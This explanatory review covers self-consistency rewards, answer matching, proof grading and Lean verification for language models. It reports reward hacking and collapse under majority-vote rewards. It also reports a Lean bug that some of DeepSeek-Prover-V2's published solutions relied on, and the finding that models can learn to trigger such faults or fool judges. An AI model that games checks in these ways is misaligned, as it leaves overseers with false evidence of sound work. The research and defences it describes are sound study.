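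Ding also trained a small neural network to compare sums of digits. A version built so that no parameter could shift all answers the same way never collapsed, and restoring such a parameter brought collapse back. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates in small networks. The theory was much worse at predicting which networks would collapse, and one that should have been safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the results don't justify using the formula to choose the size of a real training set.

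This mechanism would explain why He and colleagues saw collapse only with larger sets. It also fits Wilson and colleagues' condition for failure, because a habit of answering 0 is an error common to all problems. They found a faint sign of such an error early in training. The cosine between errors at different steps averaged 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, and the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated ones would.

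The practical advice still conflicts. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh, varied problems and warn that errors may accumulate when a model sees the same ones repeatedly. But He and colleagues trained a model on the same 32 problems for 600 passes without a collapse, while training on larger sets failed. Their evidence should count for more for long runs, because that is what they tested.

The two groups that tried fixed pseudo-labels also disagree. Shafayat and colleagues took the labels once from the original model and found that training became more stable, with about the same accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels delivered much less of the correct update than fresh votes did. Both could be true if the model learns less from fixed labels at each step but the labels cannot drift towards a single answer.

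### Gains that may not come from the votes

Some of the improvement might have happened with almost any reward. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues reported that random or incorrect rewards sometimes helped a model as much as correct ones. Later work has found this mainly with Qwen models, which most of the experiments above also used. Rahman and colleagues replaced reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, which is the label a majority vote produces when it fails. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% of the labels replaced this way, but Llama models got worse results once half the labels were wrong.

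One possible reason is that training teaches a model to finish its answers. Zuo and colleagues' results by difficulty suggest this. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest, which suggests that something other than difficulty was limiting its accuracy. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. Training cut this average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy on them to 71.2%. A model that keeps writing until it reaches the limit can gain a lot from any reward that favours a short response with a clear final answer.

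Contamination is another possible reason. If a model saw the benchmark's problems before this training began, even a poor reward might bring out answers it had memorised. Wilson and colleagues found almost no overlap between their training problems and the hardest MATH-500 problems, but that check does not cover the far larger body of text Qwen was originally trained on.

AIME 2025 is a better test because Qwen2.5-Math-7B came out in 2024. Yan and colleagues report that TTRL raised the model's accuracy on that contest from 4.6% to 19.0%, or about four more problems. Memorised answers cannot explain the gain, though better formatting could explain part of it.

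So the published gains probably overstate how much models learn from the votes. A developer can check this by running the same training with random rewards and by testing a model from another family.

### Using majority rewards in practice

The easiest sign of collapse to detect is a sudden increase in how often unrelated problems receive the same final answer. The program can count this without labels and should stop the run when it happens. In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, the reward and the distance between the current and original models' output probabilities also jumped just as accuracy fell. A gradual rise in agreement is normal. The randomness of the text is harder to interpret, because it can fall during healthy training and rise sharply after a collapse.

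A small labelled set makes early stopping possible. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped training where accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step. With one answer per problem, a score near 50% has a standard error of almost four percentage points, so a set this small can be used to detect a collapse but not a slight decline.

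On current evidence, it is safest to train on sets of up to 128 problems, which suits a developer who wants to adapt a model to one test. For a larger collection, Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of DAPO on which the model's answers agreed most, a selection that also requires no labels. The model showed no reward hacking in three passes over this subset, and its accuracy came close to that of training on all of DAPO with reference answers.

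Majority rewards work much better for some models than for others. In Rahman and colleagues' longer runs, only Qwen models specialised in mathematics kept improving. A small Llama model also benefited, but only after the researchers fine-tuned it on solutions with the reasoning written out. Fine-tuning on solutions without the reasoning did not help.

He et al. suggest a short trial run for comparing models. With settings chosen to speed up failure, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer also gained more from training with reference answers. The paper defines collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match those from reference answers, so measuring it this way requires labels, although the paper presents the trial as requiring none.

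A stricter rule for accepting a majority can keep out some wrong labels. Yan and colleagues reward the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise rare answers written with above-average uncertainty. Under this rule, the wrong answer 56 would get no reward when it leads 147 by 40% to 30%, but it would still be rewarded in the batch of five, where it has 60% of the votes.

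With 32 votes per question, the full method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 26.9% on AIME 2025, against 16.8% for TTRL, a difference of three problems. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, TTRL peaked at 14.5% and then declined, while the full method reached 41.6%. The two methods were level on MATH-500. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the full method scored about two points lower than TTRL on Minerva.

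## What a task must have for these checks to work

A minimum vote share is meant to separate right majorities from wrong ones using only the model's answers. No such rule can work on every question, and two geography questions are enough to prove it.

### The same answers, different truths

Los Angeles is west of Las Vegas. Most people believe that it is also west of Reno, an example from *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, but Reno is farther west. Suppose a model answers yes to both questions in 80% of samples. A rule that sees only the samples gets the same kind of input each time, so it returns yes with the same probability, *q*, for both. It is right with probability *q* about Las Vegas and 1 − *q* about Reno, and its average accuracy on the pair is

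½[*q* + (1 − *q*)] = ½.

A plain vote gets one question right and the other wrong. Drawing 10,000 samples or raising the threshold can change *q* but not the average. A rule that sometimes abstains does so equally often on both questions, so half the answers it gives are wrong. Doing better requires information from outside the samples, such as a map.

Wang and colleagues split a vote's error into chance error and modal error. They call modal error "generally unidentifiable without external supervision" and add that a wrong but decisive majority can look highly reliable.

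Voting works as well as it does because, in many subjects, questions like the one about Las Vegas outnumber questions like the one about Reno. In the original paper on voting, a different group of Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they vary, agree on a final answer more than incorrect ones do. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that this depends on the subject, because mistakes behave like random noise in only some subjects. A developer therefore has to set an agreement threshold using labelled questions of the same kind. If majorities of 80% are right about 90% of the time, testing 100 of them measures that rate with a standard error of three percentage points.

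Some statistical methods assume this regularity instead of measuring it. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) accounts for hard questions that make many models fail together, but its equations set every model's accuracy on the hardest questions at 50%. They therefore leave out questions like the one about Reno, which most competent respondents get wrong.

Another approach is to collect more than votes. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) describes the "surprisingly popular" algorithm, which asks each respondent for an answer and an estimate of how many others will give it. It picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. Suppose 80% say that Los Angeles is west of Reno, but respondents predicted on average that 88% would, because the people who know the map expect most others to get it wrong. "No" gets 20% of the votes, more than the predicted 12%, so the algorithm picks it. The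 two geography questions can now produce different inputs, so the argument above no longer applies to them. It would still apply to two questions with the same votes and the same predictions. The method also needs respondents who know both the truth and how unpopular it is, and repeated samples from one model may not include any.

Researchers also use votes to produce labels. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) sets out a protocol for classifying texts that takes the most common label from eleven models as an approximation to the ground truth. If two labels tie, the protocol picks the one that comes first alphabetically. The vote requires no labelled data, but measuring how close the approximation comes on a new task does.

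### Five conditions

| Condition | Exact answer matching | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer exists, whatever any model says | Needed | Needed |
| Only one answer is right | Needed, unless a program can recognise every right answer | Needed |
| The answer is short, and a program can decide whether two answers are equivalent | Needed | Needed |
| The answer is hard to guess | Needed | Less important |
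| Wrong answers scatter | Not needed | Needed, unless the right answer has over half the votes |

Matching also requires somebody to have stored the right answer.

When a task has several right answers, a developer can check an answer with a program that recognises all of them, instead of comparing it with one reference answer. This doesn't help with voting, because a developer who has such a program has no reason to hold a vote.

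Exact matching takes one comparison per response, while majority voting requires sorting the responses into groups of equivalent answers. For 32 responses, that can take up to 496 comparisons unless the program first converts every answer to a standard form.

A matching program accepts any correct answer, including a lucky guess. In a vote, blind guesses add about equally to each option's count, so they narrow the leader's margin without changing which answer leads. A wrong hunch shared by many voters does more damage because their votes all go to one answer.

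Strictly speaking, voting requires only that the right answer be more likely than any single wrong one. If a question has *k* wrong options and the errors spread evenly over them, a right answer with probability *p* leads when *p* > (1 − *p*)/*k*, which simplifies to

*p* > 1/(*k* + 1).

The right-hand side is the accuracy of random guessing. With four options, 26% accuracy is enough if the errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. If every error falls on the same wrong option, accuracy must be above 50%. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) treats agreement as a sign of a correct answer as long as individual accuracy is above chance. That holds for a single yes-or-no question, but with four options the errors must also be spread fairly evenly.

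Variety among the answers does not guarantee that their errors are weakly correlated, and Douven distinguishes the two. Suppose three thermometers in an 18-degree room read 22, 24 and 26 degrees. The readings differ, but all are too high, and nobody can detect that from the readings alone.

### One problem in five versions

A whole number has an odd number of divisors exactly when it is a perfect square. For example, 36 has nine: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 36. A teacher could turn this fact into five tasks.

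| Task | Right responses | What the task lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Find how many numbers from 1 to 1,000 have an odd number of divisors | 31 | Nothing, though 31 is small enough to guess |
| Give any number above 1,000 with an odd number of divisors | 1,024, 1,089, 1,156 and so on | A unique answer |
| Prove that only perfect squares have an odd number of divisors | Any valid proof | A unique, short answer that a model could not simply copy from the question |
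| Write a program that counts such numbers up to any limit *N* | Any program that always returns the right count | A unique answer, and a general way to decide equivalence |
| Explain the fact to a twelve-year-old | Many, of varying quality | All of the conditions, apart from the facts inside the explanation |

Both checks suit the first task. Voting can still fail on it if most solutions leave out 1 as a square and give 30. Raising the limit from a thousand to a billion changes the answer to 31,622, which is much harder to guess.

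On the second task, a matching program with 1,024 as its reference answer would reject 1,089, which is also correct. A better program counts the divisors of the number the model proposes. Voting does badly because correct responses are spread across many numbers, while wrong responses may agree on one. If six responses name six different squares and two responses name 2,000, the vote returns 2,000, which is wrong because it has 20 divisors.

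The third task asks for a proof that only perfect squares have an odd number of divisors. The conclusion is given in the question, so comparing final answers would accept every attempt. One proof pairs each divisor *d* of *n* with *n*/*d*, which leaves a divisor without a partner only if *n* = *d*². Another adds one to each exponent in the prime factorisation of *n* and multiplies the results to get the number of divisors. This number is odd only if every exponent is even, which makes *n* a square. Both proofs are valid, but they share hardly a line. A proof's validity is still a matter of fact, but someone has to check the steps, since wrong reasoning can end in a true conclusion.

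For the fourth task, one program might count the divisors of every number up to *N*, while another takes the square root of *N* and rounds down. Their code is very different, but they return the same results. No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always return the same results, so developers usually run a program on test inputs instead.

An explanation for a twelve-year-old can contain clear errors, such as a claim that 12 has an odd number of divisors. But whether to begin with pairs of divisors or a drawing depends on the child. If most of the model's explanations use the number 36, that shows the model tends to use that example, but it doesn't show whether the child will understand it.

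### When there is no reference answer

People often describe a task as having "no ground truth" when they mean one of four different things, and the remedies differ.

Some tasks have answers that nobody knows yet but that a program could check. FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's collection of unsolved research problems, includes one that asks for a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular group of symmetries. According to Epoch AI's introduction, mathematicians believe that such a polynomial exists but have not found one, although a program could check a proposed polynomial quickly. Often a program can check only one of the possible answers to a question. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* notes that a program can verify an object with the required properties but not a claim that no such object exists. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that its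 programs could confirm. A model's failure on one of these problems is therefore weak evidence about the model, much weaker than a success would be. Human Progress quotes Epoch AI's announcement that an AI had solved one of them, a conjecture published in 2019 by the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson.

A forecast has a right answer, but it isn't known until later. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a question on a prediction market, asks for the best result by the end of 2026 on the hardest part of FrontierMath. At one point traders put a 57% probability on a score between 60% and 80%, and only 4% on a score of 90% or more. The score later reached 98%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model. One surprise does not show that the traders were poor forecasters, since events with a probability of 4% should happen one time in 25. Judging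 them takes many questions with known outcomes. Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, avoided the wait by testing groups on existing knowledge, but a group that knows many facts may still be bad at predicting events.

Some questions only partly specify the answer. Under Manifold's rules, an updated version of the test counts if it has comparable difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that 12 of the Tier 4 problems were corrected and seven removed in June 2026, which left 43. Somebody has to decide whether the revised set is comparable, and the rules give no method for deciding. When a question is incomplete, a model's samples can split by interpretation. If the kennel problem did not say "for a week", some responses would answer 21 and others 147, and a vote would return the answer to the more popular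 reading. More samples would only show more clearly which reading is popular, so the question itself has to be completed.

Other questions have no single right answer. If 60 out of 100 people find a joke offensive, that does not mean there is a 60% chance that the joke really is offensive. *Express Your Doubts* criticises research that treats such proportions as measures of correctness. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* reports that people give the majority's answer faster and with more confidence, and that the difference grows with the size of the majority. This pattern appears in several domains, including some where responses are neither true nor false, so a large and confident majority is not evidence that a question has a right answer.

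### Changing the task to fit the check

Developers can often rewrite a task so that a program can check it. For IMO-AnswerBench, Luong and colleagues rewrote olympiad problems whose answers were hard to compare or easy to guess. One problem asked for all whole numbers from 2 upwards with a certain property, and the answer was every odd number and every power of 2. The new version asks how many numbers from 2 to 2,000 have the property. The answer is 1,009, which is 999 odd numbers plus ten powers of 2. A program can easily check this number, but a wrong description of the set would pass if it gave the same count.

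Another problem was to determine whether a whole number with a certain property exists, which a model could get right half the time by guessing. Luong and colleagues changed the task to finding the smallest such number for a slightly different equation. The new answer is 3, so a model that tries small numbers may still guess it.

A geometry problem lost more when it was rewritten to have a short answer. The original asked for a proof that an angle is 45°, and the new version asks for the size of the angle divided by three. A model could assign coordinates to the points, calculate the angle numerically and answer 15 without proving anything. Luong and colleagues acknowledge that most olympiad geometry problems ask for proofs. The geometry part of their benchmark leans towards angles and lengths because those have short answers.

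Multiple choice makes it possible to check questions from many more subjects. He and colleagues describe a project called Nemotron-CrossThink that collects questions on law, physics and social science from the web and converts them to this format for training. The conversion makes guessing much easier. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of four-option questions and guesses evenly on the rest, its expected accuracy is

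*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest scores about 55%, and about 27% of its rewards in training are for correct guesses. Providing options also changes the skill being tested. Solving an equation is harder than substituting four proposed solutions into it, and a lawyer's work includes thinking of the arguments that a multiple-choice question would list. Options also weaken voting as a check, because wrong answers coincide far more often when there are only four options.

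FrontierMath avoids most guessing and still covers advanced mathematics. The prompt specifies the type of answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression, and the model submits a program that must return it within 30 seconds. The model is also asked to explain its reasoning, but the explanation does not affect the score.

*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes how mathematicians, most of them professors or postdoctoral researchers, wrote the Tier 4 problems. Each mathematician spent several weeks on a short research project in their own field, then compressed the result into one question whose answer a program could check. This leaves out much of the mathematician's work, such as choosing a question worth asking and proving the result.

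The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it appeared in July 2025. Epoch AI declared it saturated in September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. This meant that at least one model had solved each problem in at least one attempt. Astra itself scored 97.6%, about one problem short of perfect. Jay Pantone, who wrote that last problem, said that earlier AI systems had found numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own. A shortcut that produced the right number would have earned the same point. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that making an answer hard to guess does not ensure that the problem tests reasoning.

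The format also limits which problems a benchmark can include. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that asking only for integers and other concrete expressions changes the nature of the problems, and suggests that this is the main reason models' FrontierMath scores differed from the author's own tests. Epoch AI acknowledges a similar limit in its Open Problems collection. Each problem needs a checking program, which excludes "very many important questions in mathematics" and favours problems that ask for a concrete object or an algorithm. As a result, the collection leans towards combinatorics and number theory.

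*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a newer benchmark that does not require a short answer. Five models had to prove or disprove each of 68 open problems in the proof assistant Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other models solved none. Much of the gap between 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% here probably comes from difficulty, because nobody had solved these problems, while the author of each Tier 4 problem already knew the answer. But most mathematical research ends in a proof, and the saturation of Tier 4 is evidence only about research questions that end in an answer a program can compare with a known one.

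## Proofs, where the answer alone is not enough

Crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is the right answer, but the method is invalid because it also turns 16/65 into 1/5. Exact answer matching would still accept the 1/4, and a majority vote would count it together with every 1/4 that came from dividing top and bottom by 16. This may not matter to someone who only needs the number, but when a task asks for a proof, the reader wants the reasoning. In this section, a false positive is therefore a flawed argument that a verifier accepts.

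### How often right answers rest on wrong reasoning

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use the cancelled sixes to illustrate one of six faults they found in a small model's solutions that had correct final answers. The model also treated a rule as true for all values after testing only a few, and divided by *x* without ruling out zero. In what they call miracle steps, the reasoning goes wrong and then the correct result appears with no steps leading to it.

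To see where such results came from, the researchers made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other faults. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised some answers. The test shows that the model could often reach the answer without the reasoning, but it doesn't show how the model had learned to do so.

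The rate of unsound solutions depends heavily on the problems. It was under 10% for grade-school problems in *Large Language Monkeys*, but it is higher for competition problems. On AIME 2024, Mang and colleagues' model found a right answer with sound reasoning for 26.7% of the problems in 1,024 attempts. Counting final answers alone raised that figure by 31 points, so more than half of the problems that appeared solved had only unsound solutions.

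Leading models of 2025 also attempted 32 questions on which every right answer from the small model had rested on unsound reasoning. GPT-5 used flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. Unsound solutions are especially likely on these questions, so the rates on ordinary competition problems are probably lower.

### Proof scores since 2025

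In early 2025, models that did very well on AIME, where only the final number counts, struggled to write rigorous proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) showed this by testing 11 leading reasoning models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six proof problems. Later that year, Luong and colleagues measured the gap with IMO-Bench, which contains both short-answer and proof problems. Human experts marked each proof out of seven.

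| Model | Short answers | Proofs, 2025 US olympiad | Proofs, newly written problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 52.4% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| Gemini Deep Think | 80.0% | 69.0% | 61.1% |

The columns use different problems, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The drop from the olympiad to new problems is more suspicious, because the contest was months old by then. Grok 4 (heavy) fell the most, from 76.2% to 11.1%, and Luong and colleagues suggest overfitting. The version of Gemini Deep Think in the table, which had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, fell much less.

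Progress since then has been very fast. In October 2026, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues called AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), reacting to OpenAI's release that month of 722 mathematics papers. Three of those papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the proof assistant Lean. Checking proofs is now at least as pressing a problem as producing them.

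### Voting on verdicts

A program cannot choose among proofs by majority vote, because two valid proofs, such as the divisor proofs by pairs and by prime exponents, may not match. But a verdict on a proof can only be "valid" or "invalid", so several graders, or several samples from one grader, can read the same proof and vote on the verdict.

Majority voting works badly for proofs because graders miss errors more easily than they find them. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that strong and weak models accept valid proofs at about the same rate but differ greatly in how many flawed ones they catch. They propose pessimistic verification, which rejects a proof if any grader finds an error.

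If each grader accepts a given proof with probability *q*, independently of the others, a majority of five accepts it with probability

10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵.

Under the pessimistic rule, all five graders must accept the proof, which happens with probability *q*⁵. Suppose each grader accepts 32% of flawed proofs and rejects 8% of valid ones, close to the researchers' figures for a single reading by GPT-5 mini.

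| Error | One grader | Majority of five | Pessimistic rule with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a flawed proof (false positive) | 32% | 19% | 0.3% |
| Rejects a valid proof (false negative) | 8% | 0.5% | 34% |
| Accepts a proof whose flaw each grader misses 60% of the time | 60% | 68% | 8% |

The pessimistic rule accepts almost no flawed proofs, but it rejects a third of the valid ones. The result in the bottom row has the same cause as the failure of answer voting when the most common answer is wrong. If a single reading is more likely than not to miss a flaw, a majority vote is even more likely to miss it.

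Real graders' errors are correlated, because some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose each grader misses the flaw 4% of the time in half of the flawed proofs and 60% of the time in the other half. The average is still 32%, but a majority of five now accepts 34% of flawed proofs, slightly more than a single grader does. The pessimistic rule accepts 4%. Neither rule can catch a flaw that no grader can see, however many graders there are. If all five graders always gave the same verdict, both rules would have exactly the error rates of one grader. Correlation therefore reduces both the false positives that the pessimistic rule prevents and the false negatives that it adds.

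On 300 human-graded proofs, Huang and colleagues found that majority voting hardly improved as they added readings, while the pessimistic rule, which rejects a proof if any reading finds an error, improved steadily. In their best version, the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error. With up to seven such checks, GPT-5 mini caught 84% of flawed proofs, compared with about 68% in a single reading, but its acceptance of valid proofs fell from 92% to 86%. If false alarms were independent across seven readings, 44% of valid proofs would have been rejected, so the false alarms probably fell on many of the same proofs.

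Some of those apparent false alarms were correct. The researchers reviewed 20 proofs that the human graders had marked as valid and GPT-5 mini had rejected. In ten, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed. Six had minor errors, and the objection was baseless in only four. For a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. A pessimistic rule therefore works much better with a strong grader than with a weak one, though the people who designed the method did this review, and an independent one would be better evidence.

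They also used the method to improve proofs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and revised them until the checks found no error. It scored 13 points out of 42 without checking, 17 with 12 parallel readings of the whole proof, and 22 with the version that divides the proof into parts. That version used nearly eight times as many tokens as writing the solutions once. Seven of the nine extra points came from a single problem, and the score on another fell by two, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

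### Grading proofs on a scale

A grader can also give partial credit. For IMO-Bench, Luong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark each proof out of seven, using the problem, a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its average marks for 14 models had a correlation with those of human experts of 0.96 on a basic set of 30 problems and 0.93 on an advanced set. Across 170 of the team's own experimental systems, the correlation was 0.87.

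Grading single proofs went much worse. In IMO-GradingBench, the source of the 300 proofs above, models sort 1,000 proofs into four roughly equal categories, from correct to incorrect. The best model, o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of the difference is that these graders had no reference solution or guidelines. The rest probably comes from averaging, because random errors in marks largely cancel over 30 problems, so a grader can rank models well and still be unreliable on any one proof. Even with a reference solution, the automatic grader sometimes overlooked high-level errors of logic or marked down valid but unconventional proofs. The same model was almost never wrong when grading short answers, which is a far easier task.

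Human experts also give different marks to the same proof. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in 48 solutions to the 2025 US olympiad and had two experts mark the solutions. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. They still agreed with each other more than any of 20 models agreed with them.

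Ospanov and colleagues tried to improve on a majority vote over 16 marks. In their method, the model writes a justification for every mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judges how fair each one is, with more checks on the marks that look most promising. This did better than the vote, but their graders ran at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little variation between samples. A vote at a higher temperature would have been a fairer comparison.

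### What checking every step costs

A system can break a solution into steps and have judge models check each one, rather than judging the whole solution at once. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system with open models. The system rewrites a solution so that each step is supported by a citation, a computation or information given in the problem. It certifies the answer if the judges accept every step, possibly after repairs, and otherwise declines to answer.

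The researchers ran the system three times on 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, the graduate science test. It certified 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of the certified answers were right, compared with 56.3% of the model's first answers. Its advantage was smaller over a vote that could also decline to answer. Checking one question took about as many output tokens as generating eight more solutions. A vote of eight that answered only when agreement was high enough also covered 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of its answers were right. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% confidence interval from −8.2 to +18.5. A vote of 30 answered 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of those right, but used 1.57 times as many tokens in total as the step checker.

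Certification is harder to justify on easier problems. On 100 problems from MATH-500, where 93% to 97% of first answers were already right, it raised accuracy by at most five points and left 13% to 27% of attempts unanswered. A refusal also does not always mean that a judge found a fault. In a diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed problems ended before a judge saw any step, because the system had failed to rewrite the solution in a valid form.

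The remaining reason to use such a system is that it returns a checked argument as well as an answer, so Gupta and colleagues had other language models audit the certified arguments without access to the answer key. The auditors accepted only 61.0% to 67.6% of them. In 25 of the 105 certified cases, the answer was right but the main auditor rejected the reasoning.

The auditors may also be unreliable. Within each of two pairs of open models, the auditors agreed about as often as chance would predict. This is partly because they rarely rejected anything. Two auditors that each accept 90% of arguments at random would agree 82% of the time. Without verdicts from people or a proof assistant, nobody can tell how many of the certified arguments were valid.

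### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant removes the need for a grader's judgement about the steps. In Lean, somebody first writes the claim in a formal language. The claim that only perfect squares have an odd number of divisors could look like this:

`theorem odd_divisors (n : ℕ) (h : Odd n.divisors.card) : IsSquare n`

Here *n* is a natural number, *h* is the assumption that *n* has an odd number of divisors, and the conclusion, after the last colon, is that *n* is a square. Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, defines "divisors" and "IsSquare".

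A person or a model then writes the proof, mostly as commands that tell Lean how to find the next steps. Lean expands these commands into a complete derivation that spells out every step in basic logical rules, and a small program called the kernel checks it. The commands can be arbitrarily complicated, because a mistake in them should produce a derivation that the kernel rejects. The kernel needs no reference proof, so it would accept both the proof by pairs and the proof by prime exponents.

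This is much stronger evidence than any number of favourable verdicts from judge models, but it depends on the kernel actually checking the whole proof and on the kernel being correct. Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a false theorem through, as Xena notes. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe several ways around the kernel:

- A file can assume the claim as an axiom, and a "proof" then only has to cite it.
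- The command `native_decide` relies on Lean's compiler, a far larger program than the kernel, and bugs in compiled code have produced proofs of false statements.
- In versions before 4.20.0, a bug in the command `apply?` let Lean report success for a theorem that the kernel had not checked. At least three published solutions by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it.

The last case is a risk for anyone who uses Lean to reward a model in training, because the model can learn to trigger such a fault, just as other models learned to fool judges. A separate tool called comparator now rechecks proofs, allowing only a conservative set of axioms and forbidding the riskier commands. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available checking during training.

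### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026, AI models produced computer-checked proofs of a 1979 conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The conjecture concerns two similar calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows are 1, 2 and 3, 4, the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, and the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For the three-by-three table of the numbers 1 to 9, *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) gives a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

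The determinant and the permanent of a table differ only in their signs, but there are fast methods for computing the determinant of a large table and none is known for the permanent. According to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026), the work of computing the permanent keeps doubling as the table grows, even with the best known method that uses only addition and multiplication. VP is roughly the class of formulas that can be computed with a modest number of additions and multiplications, and VNP is a class that contains all of VP and includes the permanent. Valiant conjectured that the two classes differ.

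Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP by an internal Claude model on November 23. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 70-page paper and a Lean version of about 73,000 lines in 324 files. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later. It used a different approach and came with 440,000 lines of Lean, according to the Chinese news report *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026).

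The kernel has checked all of those 73,000 lines for missing steps, so people only have to read the final theorem and the definitions behind it. According to 凤凰网, Lean cannot check whether its theorem matches the one in the paper, whether an assumption is missing or whether a definition has changed. For example, if the Lean definition of a calculation had left out multiplication, the theorem would be far easier to prove and would have no bearing on Valiant's conjecture.

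The conjecture contains a trap of this kind. Claude's paper proves it over every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. In some of these systems 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant. A formal statement that the permanent is hard to compute over every field would therefore be false. A proof that separates VP from VNP in those systems has to use a formula other than the permanent, and a reader of the Lean statement should check that its definition of VNP allows for this.

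Having two proofs helps with this check, because the companies are less likely to have made the same mistake if they wrote their formal statements separately. A further Lean proof that each statement implies the other would show that the two mean the same thing, but not that they mean what Valiant meant.

### Whether the formal statement means what was intended

Small differences between ordinary mathematics and Lean can change what a statement means. Every positive perfect square has an odd number of divisors, but the obvious Lean version, which omits "positive", is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, which is a square, and Mathlib gives it an empty set of divisors. Subtraction of natural numbers also stops at zero in Lean, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero.

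Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults in five widely used Lean benchmarks. Their programs checked 13 released versions, containing about 10,000 problems, many duplicated, and raised 4,833 warnings. Most were about hazards that may be harmless, such as division by a number that might be zero. Another program could confirm only 398 of the warnings as real faults, and 199 of these were unsafe axioms or placeholders in one benchmark, ProverBench. The counts show that such faults are common enough to affect scores, but they don't give an error rate for Lean benchmarks.

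The faults can raise or lower scores. The researchers corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. One model then solved three of the corrected versions and another solved two, though neither had solved any of the originals. Other statements were too easy because they left out part of the problem, and repairing a set of these lowered the models' scores. Some had contradictory assumptions, which make any conclusion provable. Such faults also occur outside benchmarks. An AI system called Aristotle solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems by finding a trivial proof of a formal version that was weaker than Erdős had intended.

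Language models can help find these mismatches but cannot yet settle them. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to check 92 problems against their Lean versions, it found 91% of the known faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Human reviewers also miss mismatches. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested translations of 227 textbook statements into Lean and found at least three cases in which a majority of human reviewers had accepted an unfaithful translation. These mistakes came to light in Lean, presumably through proofs that the two versions differed.

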